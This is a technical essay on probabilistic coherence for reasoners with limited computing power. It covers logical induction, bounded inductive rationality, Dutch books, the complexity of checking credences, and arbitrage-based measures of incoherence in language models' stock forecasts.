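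Logical inductors are also calibrated, with one qualification. Among the sentences they price at about 0.80, the proportion that are true will converge to about 0.80 as more sentences are included, if it converges at all. It may not. Suppose the first sentence depends on one remote digit of pi, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. Pricing each sentence at 0.50 is sensible, but the overall proportion of true sentences will swing up or down with each new group, so the reasoner will look badly calibrated most of the time. The problem goes away if we check only a series of sentences where the reasoner could have learned whether each one was true before pricing the next.

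### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve things that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner with limited time, and report that logical inductors satisfy all of them, although the definition mentions only two: that a computer can run the method and that no efficient trader can exploit it. This is good evidence that the definition captures something important. But their longer 2016 paper lists seventeen, and logical inductors clearly fail three of the other five, including efficiency and the ability to concentrate on a question that somebody wants answered.

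The third failure is harder to fix. We might want a reasoner to approach certainty that "every number has property P" as it checks more and more cases and never finds an exception. No computable method can do this for every such claim and also become coherent in the long run.

The main problem with using the criterion to judge an answer today is that it doesn't apply to any particular day. If we took a logical inductor and set all its prices to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited winnings from one day of bad prices, or even a century of them. We therefore can't tell from a finite record of a reasoner's prices alone whether it meets the criterion.

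We also can't demand to know in advance how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could tell us, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of 1. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. Mathematicians have shown that no program can do that for the whole of arithmetic.

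Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but shares its basic idea with many practical methods of combining forecasts. They leave open whether a small market of very fast traders would handle logical uncertainty well in some limited field.

### Unlearning logical mistakes like any others

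A reasoner that loses money on a Dutch book and then learns to avoid it can still be a logical inductor. Abram Demski defends this standard, which may seem far too forgiving if you think of coherence as a law of logic. He argues that a Dutch book argument is convincing only if the bettor knows no more than you do, since nobody calls you irrational for losing to a bookmaker who has inside information about a horse race. Now suppose you have measured two sides of a right-angled triangle, and a bettor who has calculated the third side wins your money by betting on its length. You had all the data you needed, but the bettor had done a calculation that you hadn't, and we could regard the result as inside information too.

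Demski suggests we stop looking for a principled line between the two cases. A reasoner would then learn to avoid Dutch books the way it learns that the sun rises every morning, and we would ask only that its losses from any kind of mistake be limited. If a bettor keeps winning, the reasoner has grounds to stop accepting those bets, whether the bettor's advantage comes from a stable boy's tip or a faster computer.

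One objection is that probabilities make sense even for someone who can't do the calculation. If the numbers are too large to work with, you can still give coherent probabilities to the possible lengths of the third side of a triangle, and nobody who knows as little as you do can make a Dutch book against you. Demski agrees that we should use numbers for degrees of belief, but he argues that obeying the laws of probability exactly also takes computing power, and a reasoner may not have enough. It should avoid the Dutch books that are easy to find and accept that it may be vulnerable to some of the others. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could treat the laws of probability as known from the start.

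This argument is persuasive for hard calculations. For the rain pair, it explains why the first loss of 0.05 might be excusable, but only if the reasoner learns from it. A language model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations would make the same mistake with the next bettor. After a million such conversations it would have lost 50,000, and its losses could keep growing without limit. The argument therefore makes the model's repeated error look worse than a single Dutch book.

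### Testing promises of reward

Logical induction is about prices, but most reasoners also have to choose what to do. Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. This is the test described earlier, which uses only the rewards an agent actually receives. Their treatment of pi shows how the theory handles an agent that lacks only computing power.

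Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory assumes unlimited computing power, so it can only advise the agent to calculate the digit and take it if it is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that recommends the 0.6.

In their example, an agent faces a long series of such choices. In round t it can take either a sure reward that varies by round or a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. Each hypothesis on the agent's list contains a recommended option and a predicted reward. The agent can keep rejecting predictions above its own estimate only if its tests keep showing that they are too high.

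One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount. Because the reward always matches the promise, the agent's estimate must be at least as high as the sure reward from some round onwards. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will yield 0.50 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of the sure reward and 0.50.

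A high estimate carries no penalty by itself, but the agent also has to earn what it estimates. It can do that only by taking the digit when the sure reward is below 0.50 and taking the sure reward when it is above 0.50, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

Similar reasoning explains why these agents avoid Dutch books in the long run. An agent can always refuse to bet, which guarantees that it loses nothing. A hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts only that the agent will lose nothing is therefore always correct, so the agent must eventually do at least as well as it would by refusing.

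The theory's agent aims only for the best reward in the current round and ignores how its choice may affect later ones. The theory also guarantees nothing about any single decision, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give a reasoner with limited computing power the right odds for one particular conjecture. An agent learns to assign even odds to remote digits by betting on many of them, so we can't require it to get the first one right.

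### Bets that nobody can settle

Most of these arguments assume that bets will eventually be settled. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, ask what a bet could mean when no observation or calculation will ever settle it. A bet on "Bob will die" can simply pay 1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" can never be confirmed, but someone who bets on it can receive 1 immediately and give it back if Bob dies.

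Neither method works for a claim such as "this program will print the word 'done' infinitely often". The program might print the word any number of times and then never again, or go any length of time without printing it and then resume.

Valuing the bet each day as if only the numbers up to that day's date existed can give the wrong answer. For example, the claim "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but the bet would be worth 1 every day, because any finite list of numbers has a largest one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once we allow claims in which "there is" and "for every" alternate four times, no computable rule gives every bet a daily value that approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

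They solve this by turning the bet into a game, an idea from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Whoever holds the bet defends the claim, and an opponent attacks it. If the claim starts with "for every number", the opponent picks a number, and if it starts with "there is a number", the holder picks one. (Players can pick several numbers at once.) The players continue until a calculation can settle the remaining claim. The holder wins 1 if that claim is true and nothing if it is false.

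For the program that prints "done", the opponent might choose step 1,000,000. The holder must then name a later step at which the program prints the word, and they can run the program to check. For "some number is at least as large as every number", the holder must name a number first, and the opponent wins by adding 1 to it.

The price you would pay for such a bet can differ from the probability you give the claim. Suppose you are sure that a program will eventually stop printing "done", but have no idea when. To win the bet, you would have to name a step after which it never prints the word, and your opponent could beat you by finding a later step where it does. You might then pay very little for a bet on a claim you firmly believe. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that we may say something exists only if we have a way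 to find it. The difference between price and probability is a drawback for a user who wants to know how likely a claim is to be true.

They also object that logical induction takes the theorem-prover's axioms for granted, when ideally we would trust a set of axioms because relying on it had been profitable. This is a fair complaint about a standard that is supposed to cover all mathematical belief. They add that logical induction implies nothing about how the price of "there is a number with property P" relates to the prices of particular cases. This is slightly overstated, because if 7 has the property then some number does, so a logical inductor will learn to price the general claim at least as high as the claim about 7. But the price of the general claim can stay higher than any list of cases, however long, would justify. This mirrors the inductor's inability to become certain of "every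 number has property P" by checking cases.

### Requiring only what the reasoner can check

The theories so far let a reasoner make mistakes and learn from them. Benavoli and colleagues instead weaken what coherence asks of the reasoner in the first place. Alice, who must accept every bet that can't lose, can recognise such bets on a coin by looking at both outcomes. But suppose a bet depends on two unknown quantities, x and y, which could be any numbers at all, and pays

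4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴.

If this comes out negative, Alice has to pay. At x = 1 and y = −1, the four terms are 4, −4, −3 and 5, so she receives 2. Trying more values won't prove that she can never lose, because there are infinitely many. But the same formula can be written as

(2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)².

Squares are never negative, so the bet is safe and Alice should take it.

There is no known fast method for telling whether an arbitrary polynomial can be negative, but a computer can search efficiently for a way to write it as a sum of squares. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require Alice to accept a bet that can't lose only when she can efficiently determine that it can't. Their main example uses sums of squares.

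The cost is that some safe bets don't pass the check. A famous polynomial that Theodore Motzkin published in the 1960s is

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is always at least x²y². But it is not a sum of squares. Because of the terms it lacks, its x²y² term could come only from squares of constant multiples of xy, so the coefficient couldn't be negative. This argument doesn't depend on the constant term, so it still works if we add a million to the polynomial. Someone could therefore offer Alice a bet that pays at least a million whatever x and y are, and a rule based only on sums of squares would let her turn it down.

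The rule can miss sure losses for the same reason. If the final 1 were a 2, the polynomial would never be less than 1. If Alice agreed to pay out the polynomial's value and got nothing in return, she would lose at least 1 in every case, but a search for sums of squares would never reveal it.

Alice's prices also become less informative. Natural extension sets her highest buying price at the most she could pay without any risk of loss, given the other bets she accepts. If she must be able to check that there is no risk, her highest buying price can only stay the same or fall, and her lowest selling price can only stay the same or rise. Her intervals may therefore be wider than full coherence would make them, but never narrower. Benavoli and colleagues use the weaker check to approximate the full theory, and engineers can use the same technique to track uncertain quantities in a changing system.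 The check applies to the bet Alice faces today, unlike the guarantees of logical induction.

### The prime and the digit

The imaginary model gave 0.60 to "2^32 + 1 is prime". A single answer can't violate the logical induction criterion. But if the model goes on giving 0.60 every day after the theorem-prover has published the factor 641, a trader can sell it a share each day and keep the 0.60 without risk. The model must therefore eventually lower its price towards 0, though the criterion sets no deadline.

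Bounded inductive rationality sets a similar standard for the model's choices. Suppose it has to choose, for one large number after another, between a sure 0.50 and a ticket that pays 1 if the number is prime. One hypothesis uses division to check whether the number is prime, then recommends the better option and promises exactly what it will pay. These promises are always accurate, so if the division is quick enough for the hypothesis to be on the list, the model must learn to do as well as the hypothesis, which it can't do by just guessing.

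The model's 0.50 for the 10^100th digit of pi does well by both standards, as long as remote digits are as unpredictable as they seem. The claim is the hundredth in the series about every 10ⁿth digit, and a logical inductor learns to assign such claims a probability of 0.50. That probability would eventually have to go to 0 or 1, because a theorem-prover with unlimited time would compute the digit. Bounded inductive rationality is harder to apply here, because the agent learns from the rewards it receives, and nobody could pay a reward that depends on this digit. In practice, a model would have to learn its odds from digits that computers have already computed.

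Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's game adds nothing for either claim, because a finite calculation settles both and neither player has a move to make.

The work on sums of squares is about polynomials, but we can apply the same principle to arithmetic by changing an interval only when an efficient check shows that we must. For the prime, trial division would lower the model's price to 0. For the digit, no known check is fast enough, so an interval of 0 to 1 can stay, even though full coherence forbids it. But an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 could stay too, and so could a price of exactly 0.03. To explain why 0.50 is better than 0.03, we need a standard under which the model learns from other digits.

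## Can a computer meet or even check each standard?

Scoring a reasoner on actual results takes one subtraction and one multiplication per forecast, once we know the outcome. The standards based on possible worlds can take far more computing, depending on the task. In propositional logic, having coherent credences can be easy even though checking whether a given list of credences is coherent is hard.

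### Checking a list of credences

By de Finetti's theorem, a list of credences is coherent if the possible worlds can be given weights, none below 0 and summing to 1, so that each credence equals the total weight of the worlds where its proposition is true. Finding such weights is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. This one has an unknown weight for each world and an equation for each credence. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

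*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who thinks that only people with at least two of three genes get a certain disease. The doctor is therefore certain that a patient has gene 1 or 2, gene 1 or 3, and gene 2 or 3. Studies find each gene in 60 per cent of patients, so the doctor also has a credence of 0.60 in each gene. These six credences are incoherent because the hypothesis implies an average of at least two genes per patient, while the studies imply an average of 3 × 0.60 = 1.8. A bettor can exploit this by selling the doctor the three "or" bets for 1 each and buying the three gene bets for 0.60 each, which leaves the doctor 1.20 down before the bets are settled.

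| Genes the patient has | Doctor receives on the "or" bets | Doctor pays on the gene bets | Doctor's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | 3 | −1.20 |
| Two | 3 | 2 | −0.20 |
| One | 2 | 1 | −0.20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |

Three simple sentences allow eight worlds, and n of them allow 2ⁿ. With 50 sentences, there are about a thousand trillion worlds, too many for us to write out the linear program, even if the list of credences is short.

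If a list of credences is coherent, there is a short proof of it. Finger cites a theorem that if any weighting of possible worlds reproduces k credences, then some weighting of at most k + 1 worlds does too. For a list of 100 credences, someone could give you at most 101 weighted worlds, and you could check with simple arithmetic that they fit. Incoherence is harder to prove. The stakes of a Dutch book are easy to write down, but confirming that it is one requires showing that the bets lose in every world, so a bettor could hold a Dutch book without being able to tell.

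NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give us a quick method for every other problem in NP. Satisfiability, the problem of whether any world makes a formula true, is NP-complete. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) explains that satisfiability is a special case of checking coherence, because a list that gives every formula a credence of 1 is coherent exactly when some world makes them all true. Checking coherence is also NP-complete, even for short claims like "gene 1 or gene 2". Computers can quickly find out whether such claims can all be true together, but no one knows a quick way to check whether an arbitrary list of credences in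 them is coherent.

If P and NP are different, no program can quickly check every list of credences. Most computer scientists expect that they are different, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), but nobody has proved it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics and doesn't expect to live to see a proof (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026). Others have been more hopeful since 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Researchers had long considered that conjecture a warm-up for P ≠ NP, Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Basu and Sabin quote him as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

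Many lists would still be easy to check. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still solve the satisfiability problems people care about. Finger describes how to use such a program to check coherence. The method starts with k + 1 candidate worlds, finds the weights that best fit the credences, and then searches for another world that would improve the fit. It repeats this until the credences fit or no further world helps. If no further world helps and the credences still don't fit, they are incoherent. The method can often finish after looking at a tiny fraction of the worlds.

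### The cheapest coherent reasoner

The dogmatic reasoner described earlier, which believes whatever is true in one chosen world, is plainly coherent in propositional logic without checking anything. It assigns a probability to a formula in roughly as many steps as the formula has symbols.

Such a reasoner never learns anything, because conditioning achieves nothing when every credence is 0 or 1 (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*). A slightly better reasoner could pick a thousand worlds at random, keep them, and set its credence in each formula to the share of those worlds where the formula is true. It would do a thousand times as much work and could learn a little. But after about ten observations that each ruled out half of its remaining worlds, it would have only one left.

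These methods take little computation because the reasoner chooses all its credences itself. But if it has to be certain of a long formula, such as one describing all the rules for a hospital's staff rota, it must find a world that obeys every rule, which is a satisfiability problem.

A strictly coherent reasoner faces that problem from the start, because it gives credence 0 to contradictions and to nothing else. We could therefore tell whether any formula is satisfiable by checking whether its credence is 0. If a program could quickly calculate strictly coherent credences for all formulas, P would equal NP. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) uses the same connection to prove that reasoning about the probable behaviour of random programs is hard.

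Strictly coherent credences are easy to define. For example, a reasoner could weight all worlds equally, so that its credence in a formula is the share of worlds where the formula is true. With 300 simple sentences, a formula that is true in just one world would get 1/2³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. The reasoner would almost certainly get 0 if it estimated this by sampling a trillion worlds, and it would always get 0 if it rounded to 50 decimal places. Strict coherence takes a lot of computation because it requires distinguishing numbers this small from 0, a difference few users would notice.

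It is also harder to prove that a list is strictly coherent. If a reasoner gives a formula credence 0, one world where the formula is false is enough to prove plain coherence. Strict coherence requires the formula to be false in every world, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of that for every such formula.

### Why no computer can be coherent about all of arithmetic

With unlimited time, a computer could meet or check any of these standards in propositional logic by going through all the worlds for any finite set of simple sentences. Unlimited time isn't enough in arithmetic, where Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel prove that no program can calculate coherent credences for every sentence if it must give the usual axioms probability 1.

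Suppose such a program existed and could calculate each credence as precisely as we liked. We could then use it as follows.

1. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a numbered list.
2. Take the first sentence. The credences in it and in its negation sum to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Calculate both more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0, and accept that one.
3. Take the next sentence. The credence in everything accepted so far is above 0, and it is the sum of two parts: the credence that the new sentence is true as well, and the credence that everything so far is true but the new sentence is false. At least one part is above 0, so accept the sentence or its negation in the same way.
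4. Repeat step 3 for every sentence on the list.

We never need to confirm that a credence is exactly 0, which could take forever. The accepted sentences can't contradict one another or the axioms, because a contradictory combination would have credence 0. For every sentence, we eventually accept either it or its negation. The program would therefore give us a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, and we could find out whether the theory contained a given sentence by waiting until the program reached that sentence.

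Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, rules out such a theory. Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency, but we know only that the accepted sentences are consistent, and some may be false. To see why no such theory exists, suppose a program Q checks whether the theory contains the sentence "Q outputs 1", then outputs 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The axioms can prove the result of any finished calculation, so the theory either contains a sentence that the axioms refute or lacks one that they prove.

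Q could also calculate the reasoner's credence in "Q outputs 1" to within 0.1, then output 0 if the result is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The reasoner's credence would then be wrong by at least 0.4, even though a finite calculation determines what Q outputs. Neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would remove this error.

A program can still approach coherence over time. Mercier and colleagues describe credences that a program can calculate "in the limit", meaning its guesses eventually settle on coherent values. Logical inductors' prices do this too. Mercier and colleagues find this kind of calculation unsatisfactory because we can't tell at any stage how far a guess is from its final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they often know how fast their errors shrink. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) treats coherence as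 a description of what a reasoner could know after thinking forever. In arithmetic, this seems a better use for the standard than judging a program's current credences.

The problem gets worse if we require credences to respect the fact that the only whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The credence in "some number has property P" would then have to be the limit of the credences in "one of the first n numbers has property P" as n grows. Suppose a computer can check P for any given number, and no number has it. The axioms refute each finite claim, so each has credence 0, and the general claim must too. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to more complicated sentences and prove that the reasoner would have to be certain of every truth of arithmetic. A theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that no formula of arithmetic can even define such credences.

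These results are about credences in all sentences at once. For a finite list of sentences, coherent credences always exist, and a program could store them. But no program can check every finite list of credences for coherence. A credence of 0.50 in a single sentence is coherent only if the axioms neither prove nor refute that sentence, and no program can determine this for every sentence. A search through all possible proofs will eventually reveal that an incoherent list is incoherent, but it may never end if the list is coherent. In propositional logic, by contrast, a coherent list always has a short proof of its coherence.

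### Checking a few claims at a time

A faster check is to test whether the credences within each group of at most k claims are coherent. Dragonevskiy's "ladder theorem" shows that credences pass this check exactly when they are safe from bettors whose bets involve at most k claims at a time. The check gets stricter as k rises and is complete when k reaches the number of claims. A list of 100 claims contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can easily handle, but about 17 trillion groups of ten.

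Checking credences in small groups can miss a Dutch book. In the gene example, any five of the six credences are coherent, so only a check of all six finds the fault. If we leave out the 0.60 for gene 3, for instance, the other five fit a population where every patient has gene 3, 40 per cent also have gene 1 but not gene 2, 40 per cent also have gene 2 but not gene 1, and 20 per cent have all three.

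How much a check misses depends on the size of the groups. Suppose ten horses run a race with exactly one winner, and a model gives each horse the same chance of winning. The coherent price for each horse is 0.10. The table shows the highest price that passes each check and the arbitrage profit available at that price, which is the bettor's largest guaranteed gain per unit of total stake.

| Largest group checked | Highest price that passes | Arbitrage profit | Total Brier score |
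|---|---|---|---|
| 2 horses | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 3 horses | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| 5 horses | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 9 horses | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 10 horses | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

A model that priced every horse at 0.50 would pass the check on pairs, even though its prices would add up to 5. The last column shows that an incomplete check can still be useful. Dragonevskiy proves that when credences fail a check, replacing them with the nearest ones that pass lowers their total Brier score in every possible world. Correcting the 0.50 prices with a check on groups of three would achieve about two-thirds of the improvement from full coherence.

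Asking the reasoner for more detail about each group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, for each pair among three claims, a model gives probability 1/2 to only the first being true and 1/2 to only the second being true. Its answers about each pair are coherent, but together they are not, because three claims can't all have different truth values. We could reproduce these answers only by giving some worlds negative weights. For example, we could give 1/4 to each of the six worlds where the claims' truth values are mixed and −1/4 to each of the two where they are all the same. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no reasonably short list of linear conditions on such answers can guarantee that they come from genuine probabilities. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Computational Complexity and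 the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)* (2019) that quantum theory is what coherence becomes when a computer must be able to check it quickly, and that this is why negative probabilities appear there.

Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level of the ladder, because full coherence is NP-hard to check. This doesn't follow. A reasoner that picks one possible world and believes everything true in it is coherent at every level, and needs almost no computation. Coherence becomes difficult when a reasoner also has to fit its credences to evidence.

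Even checking a small group of claims is quick only if we already know which combinations of truth values are possible. A credence of 0.10 in one long formula is incoherent if the formula is a contradiction, and it may be hard to find out whether it is. Dragonevskiy avoids this problem by generating test questions from templates, so the possible combinations are known in advance. When a model writes freely, an examiner first has to notice which of its claims are connected.

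### The cost of checking intervals

To check whether intervals avoid sure loss, we replace the linear program's equations with inequalities. In another of Finger's examples, three people observe an ant colony. One reports that at least 75 per cent of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, another that at most a third have mandibles or can't carry leaves, and the third that at most 15 per cent have mandibles. All three would be right if 70 per cent of the ants can carry leaves but have no mandibles, 20 per cent have no mandibles and can't carry leaves, 5 per cent have mandibles but can't carry leaves, and 5 per cent have mandibles and can carry leaves. In general this check is NP-complete, as it is for single credences.

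Checking Walley's stronger requirement, coherence, takes more calculation. For each claim, we have to find the lowest and highest credence that the other intervals allow, which means solving up to 200 linear programs for 100 claims. The results are also harder to prove. A few weighted worlds can show that a credence may be as low as 0.20, but to show that it can't be lower, we again have to consider every world.

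A reasoner can avoid sure loss without any computation by giving every claim an interval of 0 to 1, but coherence still requires a price of exactly 1 for theorems and exactly 0 for contradictions, as it did for the digit of pi. In arithmetic, the program Q therefore also works against coherent intervals if it uses the lower end of the reasoner's interval instead of a single credence.

### What ought a computer to do?

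If reasoners are obliged to do only what they can, then no computer is obliged to be coherent about all of arithmetic, whether its credences are single numbers or intervals. The same principle counts against requiring strict coherence about every formula in propositional logic, if P ≠ NP and "can" means "can within a reasonable time".

Coherence can still be hard to check when only personally possible worlds count. A reasoner that has noticed no connections between its claims can have any credences. But suppose it has noticed hundreds of small conflicts, such as that A and B can't both be true. If noticing them rules out every world that contains one, checking its credences against the remaining worlds is NP-complete again. Demski's rules avoid this difficulty because they apply to only one or two sentences at a time, but for the same reason they fail to rule out some Dutch books.

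None of these results shows whether "ought" implies "can". Smithies and Christensen already accept that people can't reach the ideal of logical omniscience, so they can accept that computers can't either. For those who think "ought" implies "can", the theorem about arithmetic is a better argument against that ideal than the observation that people get tired and make mistakes, because the theorem applies to every possible computer.

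But the principle excuses fewer errors than it might seem to. No program can get every sentence of arithmetic right, but for each sentence that the axioms settle, some program gets it right. The theorem doesn't excuse the imaginary model's 0.60 for "2^32 + 1 is prime", which a little division would have corrected. The NP-completeness of checking long lists doesn't excuse the rain pair either, because the model only had to add two numbers.

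To set a standard that computers can meet, we have to decide how much work to expect of them. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned A and that A implies B. This is close to the rule that Hacking refused to adopt, so it needs a limit on the number of steps. Benavoli and colleagues base the limit on what Alice can efficiently verify, and Dragonevskiy bases it on the number of claims in a group. But a standard has to be more than achievable, because a reasoner that believes whatever is true in one arbitrary world would pass Dragonevskiy's checks for groups of any size.

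## How incoherent are language models, and does it predict error?

A reasoner with limited computing power that fits its beliefs to evidence will probably never be perfectly coherent, so we want to know how incoherent it is. De Finetti's test doesn't measure this. A model that assigns a probability of 0.70 to rain and 0.35 to no rain fails the test, and so does one that assigns 0.99 to both.

### How big is a Dutch book?

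A bettor can double the guaranteed gain from a Dutch book by doubling every stake, so a measure of incoherence has to adjust for the size of the bets. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) divides the gain by the money at risk. If the model pays 0.70 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, the model supplies 0.70 of that payout and the bettor supplies 0.30. The rate of loss is the guaranteed gain divided by what the model supplies, and the rate of profit is the gain divided by what the bettor supplies. We could also divide by the total stake, which combines both contributions, or by the stake on the largest single bet.

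The table applies all four to the rain pair and to two of Schervish and colleagues' examples, in which exactly one of three outcomes will happen. For each figure, the bettor picks the bets that make it largest.

| Prices | Gain ÷ reasoner's money | Gain ÷ bettor's money | Gain ÷ total stake | Gain ÷ largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.35 (the rain pair) | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
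| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The prices for the three outcomes add up to 1.50 in both examples, so a bettor who sells the reasoner all three bets puts up 1.50 and gains 0.50. The bettor can earn a higher return against the uneven prices by leaving out the outcome priced at 0.20, because the bettor then puts up 0.70 and gains 0.30. The uneven prices are therefore more incoherent than the even ones if we divide the gain by the money the bettor puts up, and equally incoherent on the other three measures.

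The choice also matters when a reasoner has many faults. Suppose the model makes the same mistake about rain in 100 towns. A bettor can exploit all 100 pairs, but the gain and the total stake grow in proportion, so the ratio stays at 0.025. Dividing by the largest stake gives 5, a hundred times the figure for one town. Dividing by the total stake is better for comparing lists of different lengths, but the score then depends only on the worst fault, so a model could correct 99 of its 100 mistakes without changing its score.

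We can also measure incoherence by how much accuracy it loses, which for the rain pair is the 0.00125 of total Brier score we calculated earlier. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that with suitable measures, some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, such as moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences. If the model went only halfway, to 0.6875 and 0.3375, its total score would improve by about 0.0009 whether or not it rained. But they also stress that reducing incoherence is different from improving accuracy. As we saw, lowering 0.35 to 0.30 removes the incoherence but worsens the total score on a dry day.

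### Arbitrage profit

Researchers have recently measured the incoherence of language models by arbitrage profit, which is the largest guaranteed gain divided by the total stake. Andrews and Sarkar prove that arbitrage profit equals the distance from the stated credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest gap on any one claim.

The guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance. Suppose some coherent list is within 0.025 of every stated credence. If we weight the worlds to reproduce that list, the bettor's average gain is at most 0.025 per unit of stake, and nobody can guarantee more than the average. The bettor can also guarantee a profit equal to the distance. We can model this as a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes and an opponent chooses the weights. If the opponent goes first, the best choice is weights that produce the nearest coherent list. The bettor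 then puts the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap and gains exactly that gap on average. A standard theorem about such games implies that the order of moves doesn't matter, so the bettor can guarantee the same gain when going first.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecasting a share price gave credences of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one happening. The first two add up to 0.7833, not 0.8167. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each separate bet and sells a third of a unit of the combined bet gains 0.0111 whatever the price does. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each 0.0111 away from the model's.

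### Incoherence about mathematics

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane propose using degrees of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They are answering a challenge from the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked how to represent uncertainty so that people can learn just by thinking or computing. On this approach, someone unsure of a theorem is incoherent, but can become less so by calculating.

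If every world must respect mathematics, the arbitrage profit against a single mathematical credence is the credence's distance from the truth. It is 0.60 for the imaginary model's answer about 2^32 + 1, and 0.50 for its answer about the digit of pi, whether the digit is even or odd. This gives us a reason to prefer 0.50 to 0.03 for the digit, since the profit against 0.03 could be as high as 0.97. But if we only wanted to minimize the worst case, we would also choose 0.50 for "the digit is a 7", where the evidence supports 0.10. The measure therefore can't replace evidence about how often such claims are true.

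The usual formula for conditional probability can help an incoherent reasoner avoid becoming more incoherent. Suppose someone prices bets on three horses at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in a race that one of them must win. The prices add up to 0.90, so a bettor who buys all three bets is guaranteed a rate of profit of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. The reasoner must now price another bet on the second horse, with a refund if the first horse wins. Schervish and colleagues' theorem implies that any price between 0.375 and 0.50 leaves the bettor's guaranteed rate of profit unchanged. The formula gives 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and they prove that its result always falls within the safe range when the original prices add up to less than 1.

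### Fourteen questions about a share price

Andrews and Sarkar measured the arbitrage profit against 15 language models. They drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". Each model was given a stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, not counting the impossible one and the certain one. In the main test, they asked about each event in a separate session. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

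The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002. The profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too little to explain even these small conflicts. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, with a mean profit of 0.199, so on an average stock-day every coherent list of forecasts differs from at least one of its 14 answers by about 20 percentage points.

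The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but their rankings by accuracy and by coherence were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical). Coherence also distinguished the models more clearly, since 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed reliably in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score. However, several models finished training after the forecast dates and may have learned some of the outcomes in training. This would have made them both more accurate and more coherent, because true outcomes never contradict each other.

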